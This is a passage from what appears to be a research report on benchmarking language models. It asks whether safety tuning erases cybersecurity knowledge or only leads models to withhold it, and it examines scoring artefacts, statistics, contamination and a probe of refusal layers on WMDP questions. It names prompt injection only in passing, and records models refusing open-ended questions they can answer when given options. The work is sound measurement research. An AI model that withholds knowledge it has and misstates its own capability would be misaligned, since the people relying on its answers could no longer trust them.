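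Written answers need a reliable scoring method, though. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to finish with "Final answer:" and scored the replies by pattern matching. They also had a large model judge the same replies by meaning. On a sample, human readers agreed with that model's judgments 97.5% of the time.

On multiple-choice tests, scoring by pattern matching understated the accuracy of Llama-3 8B by 23.3 percentage points and that of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8, but it hardly affected the Gemma-3 models. Most of the loss for Llama and Qwen occurred when the program found an answer but the text didn't exactly match the key. For example, a program that expects "B" may reject "B, the network part". Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models as a result. If one version of a model gives short answers and the other adds explanations,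 the same fault could produce a large false difference between their scores.

Parsing errors still lower the scores of newer models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) reports that better parsing raised a Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1 in a contest built on linguistics problems. The contest isn't multiple choice and its format is stricter, so the effect on a knowledge test would probably be smaller.

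### Scores below chance

Phi-3-mini got four questions right on the 80-question CyberMetric, a score of 5%, which is too low to be bad luck. Someone picking letters at random would get 20 right on average, and would get four or fewer right only about twice in a million attempts.

The model doesn't lack general knowledge. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 68.8% on MMLU, slightly above Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 66.5%, yet Llama got 81.25% on the same 80 CyberMetric questions. Refusals are also a poor explanation for the low CyberMetric score, since the model would have to decline nearly every question about standards and disaster recovery.

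The most likely cause is that the model rarely gave a letter the program could read. Even if its readable answers were guesses, with 25% accuracy, only a fifth of its replies were readable. If they were 80% accurate, about 6% were readable. Another possible scoring failure is an error that shifted every letter by one place, which could push a good model below chance.

Small changes to the prompt can affect a model's score. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini to receive questions in a chat template, with markers that open and close the user's turn and open the model's reply. Without these markers, a model may go off topic and never choose an option. Microsoft also found that putting two hash signs before the question noticeably improved Phi-3-mini's results on many tests, though it left them out for its published scores.

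Milder formatting failures are harder to spot. A model that answers 85% of questions correctly but formats a third of its replies badly will score about 57%, which looks like an ordinary result for a weaker model. Testers need to read a sample of the replies, or at least count how many the program couldn't parse.

### What refusals do to the score

When refusals and unreadable replies count as wrong, the earlier formula for usefulness, coverage times quality, applies to the whole test:

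$$\text{score} = \text{share answered} \times \text{accuracy among answered}.$$

Take an invented model that answers 460 of 500 questions, gets 85% of those right and refuses the other 40. It has 391 correct answers, so its score is

$$0.92 \times 0.85 = 0.782,$$

or 78.2%. A second version answers all 500 with the same accuracy and scores 85%. That is a gain of 6.8 points with no change in knowledge, at least if both versions know as much about the 40 refused questions as about the rest.

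Testers don't all count refusals as wrong. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable replies out of the accuracy figure, and *ABCD* (2026) replaces a missing answer with a random one. The choice changes the result for the invented model:

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Version that refuses | Version that answers everything |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 391 of 500, or 78.2% | 85% |
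| Leave out | 391 of 460, or 85% | 85% |
| Replace with random guesses | About 401 of 500, or 80.2% | 85% |

Leaving refusals out of the score rewards a model for skipping hard questions. A model that answered only the 300 questions it found easiest, with 95% accuracy, would appear to beat both versions in the table. Even teams using the same test can differ on which replies to leave out. In CTIBench's vulnerability-rating task, the original scoring left out malformed replies, while Cisco's researchers gave them the worst possible score.

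A badly designed program can also mistake a refusal for an answer. *ABCD* describes a fallback used with MMLU-Pro, a harder test whose options run from A to J. If the usual patterns don't find an answer, the program takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J, so it would record "I can't help with that" as option I.

It's better to report the share of questions answered and the accuracy separately. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, does this by sorting replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scheme. But neither figure measures what the model knows about the questions it refused. If the invented model tried to answer those 40 questions, its score would stay at 78.2% if it knew none of the answers and made no lucky guesses, and rise to 86.2% if it knew them all.

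Published scores don't always make clear how questions were counted. Tihanyi and colleagues report 43.75% for Qwen-7B on the 80-question CyberMetric, while a table from the software company Red Hat lists 68.42%. No whole number of correct answers out of 80 gives 68.42%, but 52 out of 76 does, so someone may have dropped four questions from the total. Similarly, the original results list 81.94% for Google's Flan-T5-XXL, which matches 59 out of 72. Averaging several runs could also produce such figures.

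### How precise one score is

A test is a sample of the questions someone could ask about a subject. If a model would get a share $p$ of all such questions right, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. For a model at 85%, the margins are:

| CyberMetric version | Standard error | 95% margin |
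|---|---|---|
| 80 questions | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points |
| 500 questions | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |
| 2,000 questions | 0.8 points | ±1.6 points |
| 10,000 questions | 0.4 points | ±0.7 points |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is doubtful for CyberMetric because GPT-3.5 wrote ten questions from each piece of text. A model trained on a particular standard may get most of the ten questions about it right, while a model that wasn't may miss several. The test then provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for such groups.

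*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reports that clustered errors can be more than three times the simple ones when the same question appears repeatedly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the 500-question CyberMetric, the true margin of error would be about ±5 to ±8 points.

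### Comparing the same questions

Two versions of a model usually answer the same questions, so their answers should be compared question by question. Hard questions lower both scores and easy ones raise both, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. The tester needs a record of every answer to make this comparison, like the item-by-item results for CTIBench.

Suppose version one gets 425 of 500 questions right and version two gets 417:

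| | Version two right | Version two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Version one right** | 407 | 18 |
| **Version one wrong** | 10 | 65 |

The scores are 85.0% and 83.4%, a difference of 1.6 points. Only the 28 questions that one version got right and the other missed help decide which version is better, because both versions got the same 407 right and missed the same 65. If the versions were equally good, each of the 28 would be as likely to favour one as the other.

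The exact McNemar test calculates how often 28 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 10, in either direction:

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=18}^{28} \binom{28}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{28} \approx 0.185.$$

An imbalance this large would occur by chance almost one time in five, so it is weak evidence that the versions differ. The split would have to reach 20 to 8 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

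Pairing also narrows the 95% margin for the difference to ±2.1 points, from about ±4.5 if the tester treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions. The paired margin gives a range from 0.5 points in favour of version two to 3.7 in favour of version one.

Averaging over repeated answers to each problem can further reduce the standard error of a paired difference. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts this error at about 4 points with one answer per problem and 1 to 2 points after averaging.

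A significant result shows that two versions score differently, but not why. In the refusal example, the version that answers everything would correctly answer about 34 of the 40 questions the other refused. If the two versions agreed on all the other questions, the split would be 34 to 0, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion times. The difference in scores would be real, even though both versions contained the same knowledge.

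Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), who compare security agents with and without refusals in *Abliterated, but Better?*, point out that equal totals can hide wins and losses. If safety tuning made a model get 30 more questions about exploits wrong and 30 more about regulations right, its score would stay the same and the McNemar test would find no difference.

### Showing that two versions are equal

A small test rarely finds a significant difference between two versions of a model, even when they differ. People often misread "no significant difference" as "no difference". On the 80-question CyberMetric, if the second version missed three questions that the first got right, and got no new ones right, $p$ would be 0.25, even though the score had fallen by 3.75 percentage points.

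To show that two versions are practically equal, the tester must first choose an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would matter. A common rule is to call the versions equivalent if the entire 90% range for the difference lies inside the margin. In the 500-question example, this range runs from 0.1 points in favour of version two to 3.3 points in favour of version one. The versions therefore count as equivalent with a margin of ±5 points, but with a margin of ±3 points the tester has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

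The tester must set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick one wide enough for the test to succeed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its margins in advance. It also compares a model with itself to check that the method doesn't find differences where none exist.

More questions make equivalence easier to show. If the same proportions held on 10,000 questions, the split would be 360 to 200 and the 90% range would run from about 1.2 to 2.0 points. The difference would be highly significant, but the versions would still count as equivalent because the tester has decided that differences within ±3 points don't matter.

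A sensible margin depends on the subject. In the earlier example, the model that loses half its hazardous knowledge scores less than 0.7 points lower on the large CyberMetric, so it would count as equivalent to the original under a margin of ±3 points. But the 67.5 lost answers would lower its score on the 1,000 penetration-testing questions by almost 7 points, so applying the same margin to that topic could reveal the loss.

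### Other false differences

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each token. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable one. Tihanyi and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which helps explain why their scores varied by 3 to 4 percentage points between runs. Such variation is plausible on an 80-question test, where three answers are worth 3.75 points. On 10,000 questions, independent random choices would rarely move a score by more than one point.

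Cisco's researchers ran each security test ten times at a temperature of 0.3. On the 500-question CyberMetric, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 to 0.8 points for the models they tested. This measures only the randomness in the models' answers. Repeating the test does not reduce the margin of about ±3 points that comes from the choice of questions.

Red Hat set the temperature to zero for its own runs because the original script didn't specify one. This removes most of the variation, but Zabihi and Pelaseyed warn that the same model can still give different outputs after a restart or when the server groups requests differently. Running one version twice is an easy precaution. If its two scores differ by two points, a two-point difference between versions is very weak evidence that the versions really differ.

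Some models favour a particular answer position, often A. One question in CTIBench, the test by Alam and colleagues, is about which strategy aims to create an allowlist for valid input. All five models in the published records chose A, "Use canonicalized data", but the answer key gives B, "Assume all input is malicious". The models may share a misunderstanding, or they may have favoured the first option because they were uncertain. Shuffling the options would help distinguish between these explanations.

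Tihanyi and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the four letters, so a model that always picks A scores only 25%. But a model that favors A can still pick it when it only weakly knows that another answer is correct. If tuning changes that preference, the score may change too. Wang and colleagues asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, which averages out much of the effect.

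**Answering from the options.** A model may also find the right option without knowing the fact. Another CTIBench question asks for the definition of a Target Profile in NIST's security framework. The correct option describes "the desired outcomes an organization has selected and prioritized". A reader who had never heard of the framework could guess that a target has something to do with desired outcomes, and the correct option is also the longest. All five models got it right. When the question was which ATT&CK technique applied, the options were T1425, T1426, T1427 and T1428, which contain no such clues, and none of the five models chose correctly.

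Clues like these let a model guess correctly more often than the usual chance level, which can hide a loss of knowledge. Suppose a model scores 85%. If it guesses correctly on 25% of the questions it can't answer from knowledge, it must know the answers to 80% of all the questions. If clues raise that rate to 40%, it knows only 75%. If it then forgets half of what it knew, its score falls to 55% without clues, but only to 62.5% with them. A tester can estimate the effect by showing both versions the options without the question and measuring how far each scores above 25%.

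Two versions of a model may come with different chat templates. Zabihi and Pelaseyed found that the template files differed for one of their pairs, so they checked that both files produced identical text from a set of sample conversations. Without this check, a difference in scores could come from the prompts rather than the models.

The two versions can also differ in numerical precision. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy of Phi-3-mini, for example, takes up about 1.8 GB. The rounding slightly changes the model's probabilities, which can change its answer when two options are almost equally likely. Comparing a compressed version with refusals removed to the full-precision original would therefore measure the combined effect of compression and refusal removal.

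### Test questions in the training data

Leaked test questions distort a comparison of two model versions less if they were in the base model's training text. Both versions were then trained on them, so much of the advantage cancels out. If the questions were in the instruction-tuning data, only the later version gains an advantage, and its score may rise even if the tuning damaged its knowledge elsewhere.

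Cisco's researchers searched nine public collections of tuning data for questions from security tests. They looked for exact copies, shared runs of eight tokens, and passages with similar meaning. To find similar passages, a program turned each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the lists. A language model then judged whether those passages overlapped with the test questions.

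The table shows the share of each test's questions that they flagged in three of the collections:

| Test | Tuning data | Exact copies | Similar meaning | Similar, after the model's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | Tülu 3 | 0% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | Alpaca | 0% | 33.2% | 2.2% |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | Tülu 3 | 0% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | Primus-Reasoning | 33.4% | 13.5% | 10.2% |

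For CyberMetric, the similarity search mostly raised false alarms. Texts about security share so much vocabulary that the search rates them as similar. One test question asks what can go wrong if a developer uses a double equals sign to compare two strings in a security check. The search matched it with a general question about the difference between double and triple equals signs in JavaScript, which overlaps in subject but doesn't give away the answer to the test question.

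After the language model's check, only three CyberMetric questions remained for Tülu 3 and 11 for Alpaca. The true numbers could be higher, because the researchers say the check covered a subset of the matches. Even 11 questions out of 500 are worth up to 2.2 points, which is more than the difference between the two versions in the paired example.

Primus-Reasoning is built partly from CTIBench tasks, as its makers disclosed, and contains exact copies of a third of CTIBench's multiple-choice questions. A model tuned on it could score higher on CTIBench without learning much else about threat intelligence.

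The audit covered only tuning data, so it can't rule out that base models have seen the tests. It also can't show how much a model gains from related material that doesn't copy the tests. Cisco's researchers found that large amounts of security text in the tuning data made their knowledge tests less useful for comparing candidate models. The best way to isolate the effect of safety tuning would be to compare two models whose tuning data differs only in the safety examples.

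## Scores before and after instruction and safety training

Published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of safety training. Most are between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which differ in everything the model learned in between, including how to format an answer and when to refuse.

### From base model to instruction-tuned model

Tihanyi and colleagues included two such pairs in their 2024 CyberMetric results. The table gives the scores in per cent ("it" stands for instruction-tuned):

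| Model | 80 questions | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 38.75 | 35.80 | 37.00 | 36.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81.25 | 76.20 | 73.05 | 71.25 |
| Gemma-7B (base) | 42.50 | 37.20 | 36.00 | 34.28 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-it | 82.50 | 75.40 | 75.75 | 73.32 |

The tuned versions scored about twice as high as the base models. A model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer has to know about 14% of the answers to score 35.8%, and about 68% to score 76.2%. If the scores measured only knowledge, Llama would have learned the answers to more than half of the test during tuning.

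Tuning data probably doesn't contain enough about security for that. Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* describes a search of eight public collections of tuning data, in which security prompts made up an estimated 0.2% to 1.8%. Meta and Google may have used different data for these models, but the developer of a general chat model has little reason to include thousands of examples about disaster-recovery standards.

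More likely, the base models already had much of the knowledge but often failed to give a letter. Suppose Llama's base version gave a readable answer to only 47% of the 500 questions, and got 76.2% of those right, like the tuned version. Its score would be

$$0.47 \times 0.762 \approx 0.358,$$

which is the score it actually got. The real mix of unreadable and wrong answers may have been different, but the example shows that format alone could produce the whole gap.

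Testers can largely avoid this problem with five-shot prompting, which places five solved questions before the real one. After five questions that each end with a letter, a base model is likely to produce a letter too. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Cisco's researchers used this method to test the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, a newer release of the same size, which scored 84.8% on the 500-question CyberMetric.

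The tuned version of the newer release scored between 82.8% and 84.7%, depending on who tested it, up from 76.2% for the older tuned version. The base version rose from 35.8% to 84.8%. Better training might explain a gain of seven or eight points in both versions, but it can't easily explain the base version's gain of 49 points. Most of that gain probably comes from how the testers asked the questions.

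The 2024 pairs mostly show that tuning taught the models to answer in the expected form. They can't show what refusal training did, because a 40-point gain from better formatting could easily hide a loss of a few points from refusals or forgotten facts.

### Comparisons with worked examples

Once the base model gets worked examples, the tuned version no longer has an advantage. Two teams tested both versions of Llama 3.1-8B, and both gave the base version five examples. The scores are in per cent:

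| Test | Cisco, base | Cisco, tuned | Suryanto and colleagues, base | Suryanto and colleagues, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 84.8 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 82.8 |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 62.3 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 58.2 |
| SecBench, English | 73.5 | 72.3 | 72.8 | 59.7 |

The teams report similar SecBench scores for the base version, but their scores for the tuned version differ by 12.6 points. Tuning lowered the model's score by 1.2 points according to Cisco's figures and by 13.1 points according to Suryanto and colleagues' figures.

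Suryanto and colleagues scored the base version by comparing the probabilities it gave each answer option, and the tuned version by the text it wrote. A tuned model can therefore lose points for its wording even when it knows the answer. On SecEval, the same tuned model scored 85.5% in Cisco's tests and 35.4% in the Suryanto team's. Some SecEval questions have several correct options, and the two teams may have scored partly correct answers differently. A reader who saw only the lower figures could easily conclude that tuning had erased much of the model's security knowledge.

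The CyberMetric results are more consistent. Tuning lowered Llama's score by 0.1 points in one set of tests and 1.4 in the other. Such small drops make a large loss of general security knowledge unlikely, although most CyberMetric questions cover topics that developers have no reason to make a model refuse to discuss.

RedSage-Bench is more useful for measuring attack-related knowledge because 10,000 of its 30,000 questions cover offensive skills. Suryanto and colleagues ran it on several model pairs without worked examples. If safety training erased knowledge about attacks, scores should fall more on the offensive questions than on the general security knowledge questions. Any formatting penalty should affect both groups about equally.

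| Model | Offensive skills, base | Offensive skills, tuned | General knowledge, base | General knowledge, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 80.5 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 83.7 | 80.9 | 76.8 | 74.5 |

On average, the tuned versions lost 2.2 points on the offensive questions and 2.1 on the general ones. The offensive score fell by about half a point more than the general score for Llama and Foundation-Sec, and by about half a point less for Qwen.

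A rough calculation shows how large a loss this comparison could detect. Suppose a tenth of the offensive questions covered material that a developer would consider hazardous, and tuning erased half of what a model knew about it. Allowing for lucky guesses, a model scoring 83% would lose almost 3 extra points on the offensive questions. None of the three pairs shows a gap that large. But if only one question in 50 covered hazardous material, the extra loss would be about 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from the differences in the table.

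Safety data may also contain little about security. Cisco's researchers estimated that only 170 prompts, or 0.68%, in a collection of safety examples from the chip company Nvidia focused on cybersecurity. Other developers may use far more security data, but training that rarely mentions a subject seems less likely to damage a model's knowledge of it.

### Foundation-Sec before and after tuning

Cisco's models can be used to track security knowledge through two steps of training. Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B by training the base version of Llama 3.1-8B on a further 5.1 billion tokens of security text. It got this text by filtering over 4 tebibytes of raw web data and keeping less than 1% of it.

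This extra training left the score on the 500-question CyberMetric unchanged at 84.8%, but raised the score on CTIBench's task of matching vulnerabilities to the weaknesses behind them from 63.0% to 72.0%. Suryanto and colleagues found a gain on CyberMetric for the same two models, from 84.2% to 86.6%, so the lack of change in Cisco's tests may partly reflect Cisco's prompts or chance.

The researchers then turned Foundation-Sec-8B into an instruction-tuned version with supervised examples and preference tuning. They tried not to introduce new security facts at this stage, because earlier research suggested that doing so makes models more likely to invent answers. They also found that a varied mix of tuning data helped the model retain its existing knowledge.

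The next table compares the scores for the two versions in Cisco's reports. Each is an average over ten trials.

| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 84.8% | 83.0% | −1.8 points |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 66.2% | 64.4% | −1.8 points |
| CTIBench, matching weaknesses | 72.0% | 69.2% | −2.8 points |
| SecBench, English | 72.3% | 68.5% | −3.8 points |

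The CyberMetric difference is nine questions out of 500, or 1.8 points, which is less than the margin of about ±3 points for a single score on that test.

These scores come from two reports with different test conditions, so Cisco's researchers also compared both versions directly on three of the tests, giving each version five worked examples and again averaging ten trials. They call the result "mild degradation" in one place and "negligible differences" in another.

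Including five examples in the prompt can put a tuned model at a disadvantage, because it may write a long explanation where the examples give only a letter. The researchers left out the weakness-matching task for this reason. They also concede that the tests are too narrow to fully measure how much knowledge the model retained, and that each version's ability to follow instructions affects the results. Some of the drop in scores could therefore come from differences in answer format, as most of the large gain in the 2024 pairs probably did.

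Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct received no dedicated safety training beyond what the researchers call basic instruction tuning. It still refused or gave a safe response to 92% of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, a higher rate than Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1-8B. The figure rose to 99% when a separate model filtered its input and output.

The 92% counts safe answers as well as refusals. Some of the safe behaviour may also come from instructions that Cisco built into the chat template, which improved safety in its internal tests. The filter can't have erased anything from the model, so the rise from 92% to 99% is an example of a system becoming safer while its knowledge stays the same.

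The results could reflect a small loss of knowledge, a small formatting penalty, or both. They suggest that a model can refuse most harmful requests without losing much of its security knowledge. But HarmBench covers many kinds of harm, so a high score on it doesn't show how often the model refuses questions about hacking.

### DeepHat and a safety-tuned relative

DeepHat is a security model that its developer deliberately left uncensored and tuned for offensive work such as simulated attacks. If ordinary safety training makes models withhold answers on CyberMetric, an uncensored model should have an advantage. In Cisco's tests on the 500-question version, DeepHat scored 86.9% and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model from Alibaba, scored 85.9%, a difference of five questions.

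DeepHat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct are related, but they aren't a matched pair. Featherless' *DeepHat V1 7B* (2025), a short description of the model, names Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which specialises in programming, as its starting point. DeepHat's model card traces it to the general Qwen2.5-7B. Both can be right if the programming model came from the general one. Either way, DeepHat inherited programming training that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct didn't have.

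DeepHat's developer also says it trained the model on more than a million security questions and answers. This training may have added knowledge, and without access to the data, outsiders can't check whether it included test questions. A one-point advantage could come from this training, the different starting point, fewer refusals or luck.

The other scores don't suggest that DeepHat gained much simply from answering more freely:

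| Test | DeepHat | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| CTIBench, matching weaknesses | 66.4% | 57.2% |
| SecBench, English | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| SecEval | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 66.4% | 71.7% |

DeepHat did much better at matching vulnerabilities to weaknesses, a task close to programming, and worse on SecBench and general knowledge. This looks more like the result of different training data than of removing a general reluctance to discuss security, which would be more likely to raise the security scores together.

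Earlier DeepHat models allow a somewhat better comparison because they share a base, Llama 3.1, with the other versions in Cisco's tests. At 8 billion parameters, the base version scored 84.8% on CyberMetric, Meta's tuned version 84.7% and the uncensored security version 84.6%. At 70 billion parameters, the scores were 91.8%, 93.0% and 91.7%. Meta's version, the only one of the three with ordinary safety training, scored about the same as the others at the smaller size and slightly better at the larger one.

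This is fairly good evidence that Meta's safety training didn't substantially lower CyberMetric scores. It can't rule out small losses or detect knowledge that a model would withhold only when asked an open-ended question. The uncensored models also had extra security training, which could have made up for losses elsewhere.

### The CyberLLMInstruct scores

ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *CyberLLMInstruct*, measured how training on security material affects a model's safety. They built a set of 54,928 instructions and responses on subjects such as malware analysis and simulated phishing, and tuned seven open models on it. They report that the tuned models scored up to 92.50% on CyberMetric but were much less safe. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

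The CyberMetric scores are doubtful evidence that weaker safety releases hidden knowledge. The September 2025 version of the paper lists 28 scores after tuning, for seven models on the four sizes of the test. All 28 also appear in the original 2024 table by Tihanyi and colleagues, in the same columns but under different models. For example, the 92.50% in the later table is the original score of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct on the 80-question version.

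Two models can easily get the same score on 80 questions, but the scores also match on 10,000 questions, where many more values are possible. The tables don't show why the scores match. The version in the proceedings of a 2025 workshop still gives 92.50% as the highest score. Unless someone explains the matches or repeats the tests, these scores can't support any conclusion about how tuning affected the models' knowledge.

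Even reliable gains would be hard to interpret, because training on 54,928 security examples could both teach a model new facts and make it more willing to answer. A follow-up by the same team, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025), reports that a model fine-tuned on security data can keep or even improve its safety while remaining technically useful.

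### Refusals and accuracy at each training stage

Suryanto and colleagues tested their own model, RedSage, after each stage of training. On the offensive questions in RedSage-Bench, it scored 88.7% as a base model, 89.1% after instruction tuning and 88.5% after preference tuning. On general security knowledge, it scored 83.1%, 84.2% and 82.5%.

The small rise after instruction tuning isn't surprising, because the tuning data included 266,180 conversations about security, 38,870 of them on offensive skills. Developers often teach refusals during preference tuning, but here that stage lowered the offensive score by 0.5 points, less than the 1.7-point drop in the general score. The preference data was a general collection covering many kinds of preferences, so these results don't show the effect of refusal training alone.

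None of these scores records how often the model refused. Zahraei and colleagues measured refusals and accuracy separately in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, a 2026 revision of their 2025 study, but they tested cultural knowledge rather than cybersecurity. They asked 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Of these questions, 29 concerned subjects that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance.

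An answer scored higher the closer it was to the average response in the country:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{model's answer} - \text{national average}|}{\text{length of the scale}}.$$

For instance, if people in a country averaged 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answered 4, its accuracy would be $1 - 0.9/3 = 0.70$.

The team followed the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its tuning stages. On the 29 sensitive questions, the results were:

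| Copy of the model | Refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After preference tuning | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals almost quadrupled, while accuracy rose and then stayed about the same, as the withholding hypothesis predicts. But the table alone can't rule out a loss of knowledge. If the model increasingly refused the questions it was most likely to get wrong, its accuracy on the rest could stay high even as its knowledge got worse.

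Zahraei and colleagues therefore looked at what the models might have answered instead of refusing. At the start of each refusal, they compared the probabilities of the possible survey answers, much as testers do when scoring a multiple-choice test by letter probabilities. Across models, these hidden answers averaged 0.718 accuracy, against 0.690 for the answers the models gave openly. Of the 23 models with safety or preference training, 19 had more accurate hidden answers than open ones.

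The difference is small, and the team warns against relying on the method for any single question, because relabelling the options can change the result. When they expanded the sensitive group to 222 questions, the average advantage of the hidden answers did not hold for the added questions. The effect may be limited to the narrow range of subjects that safety training targets directly.

Refusal wasn't the only reason for poor results. The team classified 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as ones that models often refused but answered fairly accurately when they did respond. On nine others, many of them about gender equality, models answered readily but inaccurately. An average over all 29 would have mixed these two kinds of question.

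Knowing what people in Algeria think about religious tolerance is very different from knowing how an exploit works. The survey score measures closeness to an average opinion, while a security question usually has one correct answer. Developers also restrict the two subjects for different reasons, so they may train models differently. Still, the study shows that refusals can rise sharply without a matching fall in accuracy. To test this for security, researchers would need questions that models sometimes refuse, and models seem likely to refuse few of the questions in CyberMetric.

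## The same question with and without answer options

Some WMDP questions come close enough to hazardous knowledge that models refuse to answer them. In a study released in November 2026, Epifantsev and colleagues asked two small open-weight models these questions with and without the answer options. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never refused when it was given the options, even on questions it refused most of the time without them. It chose the right answer to those questions about as often as it did on questions it always answered.

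### How the study worked

The team used all 3,668 WMDP questions, of which 1,987 concern cybersecurity and the rest biology and chemistry. For the open-ended version, they deleted the options and reworded any question that depended on them, for example by changing "which of the following" to "what". They reworded 260 of the cybersecurity questions (13%), compared with 43% of the chemistry questions.

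For the multiple-choice version, the team took the model's answer to be the most probable next token in its whole vocabulary, rather than just among the four letters. They counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal, which could only overstate the refusal rate.

For the open-ended version, the models wrote replies of up to 256 tokens, sampled with some randomness. Llama replied to each question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times. A program counted replies containing phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals, but nobody checked whether the other replies were correct.

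### What the models refused

Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 open-ended replies (10.1%), and Qwen refused in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%). The team sorted Llama's questions into those it never refused, those it refused one to five times out of ten, and those it refused six or more times. Because Qwen refused so rarely, the team sorted its questions into just two groups, those it never refused and those it refused at least once.

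When the questions came with answer options, the models almost never refused in any group. Accuracy was also roughly the same across groups, and there was no statistically significant correlation between how often a model refused a question and whether it picked the right letter. Without an equivalence test, that doesn't prove the groups were equal. But in several subject areas, Llama was at least as accurate on the questions it usually refused as on those it never refused.

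The Qwen figures give a rough idea of how much knowledge the refusals can hide. The team's analysis of Qwen's internal activity used 67 questions that Qwen had refused at least once. When given answer options, Qwen got 40 of them right. This is about 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

The paper charts the cybersecurity questions separately, and they follow the same pattern. Its text gives no refusal rate or accuracy for them alone, but the totals imply that Llama refused at most 18.7% of them and Qwen at most 2.4%. Those would be the rates if every refusal had been on a cybersecurity question. The true rates are probably lower, because the biology and chemistry questions also include some that a developer would want a model to refuse.

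### When the letter and the refusal form

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 in Qwen3-8B. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations after the last layer determine the probability of each possible next token.

The team used the tuned lens to examine the model's earlier layers. This method adds a small translator to each layer, trained to estimate the model's final choice from that layer's activations. Comparing the estimates across layers shows roughly where the model settles on a reply.

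The team also tracked the token that usually opens a refusal, as a sign that one was forming. For Llama this was "I", which began 99.5% of its refusals but only 1.7% of its other replies. For Qwen they tracked "I" and "As", the start of "As a language model".

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter forms (with options) | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Refusal builds up (without options) | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

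When the question includes answer options, the probability of the correct letter rises steeply within a few layers. This rise looks the same for questions the model often refuses and questions it never refuses, and the probability of the refusal token stays near zero. Without options, the refusal token's probability rises gradually over many layers, and it rises more for questions the model often refuses. Both patterns appear in all three subjects, including cybersecurity.

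The second kind of internal evidence uses the refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that is stronger when the model is about to refuse. The team derived it from a separate collection of prompts, by comparing those the model refused with those it answered. They then measured how closely the activations for each WMDP question matched it, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert},$$

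where $h$ is the list of activations and $r$ is the refusal direction. A value of 1 means the two patterns point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. At layer 11, where the measure worked best for Llama, the results were:

| Prompts given to Llama | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, for comparison | About 0.03 |
| Often-refused WMDP questions, with options | 0.035–0.038 |
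| The same questions, without options | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful prompts, for comparison | About 0.34 |

The similarity to refusal is about a third as high with answer options as without them. When the options are present, Llama's activations for a hazardous question are barely closer to refusal than its activations for a harmless one.

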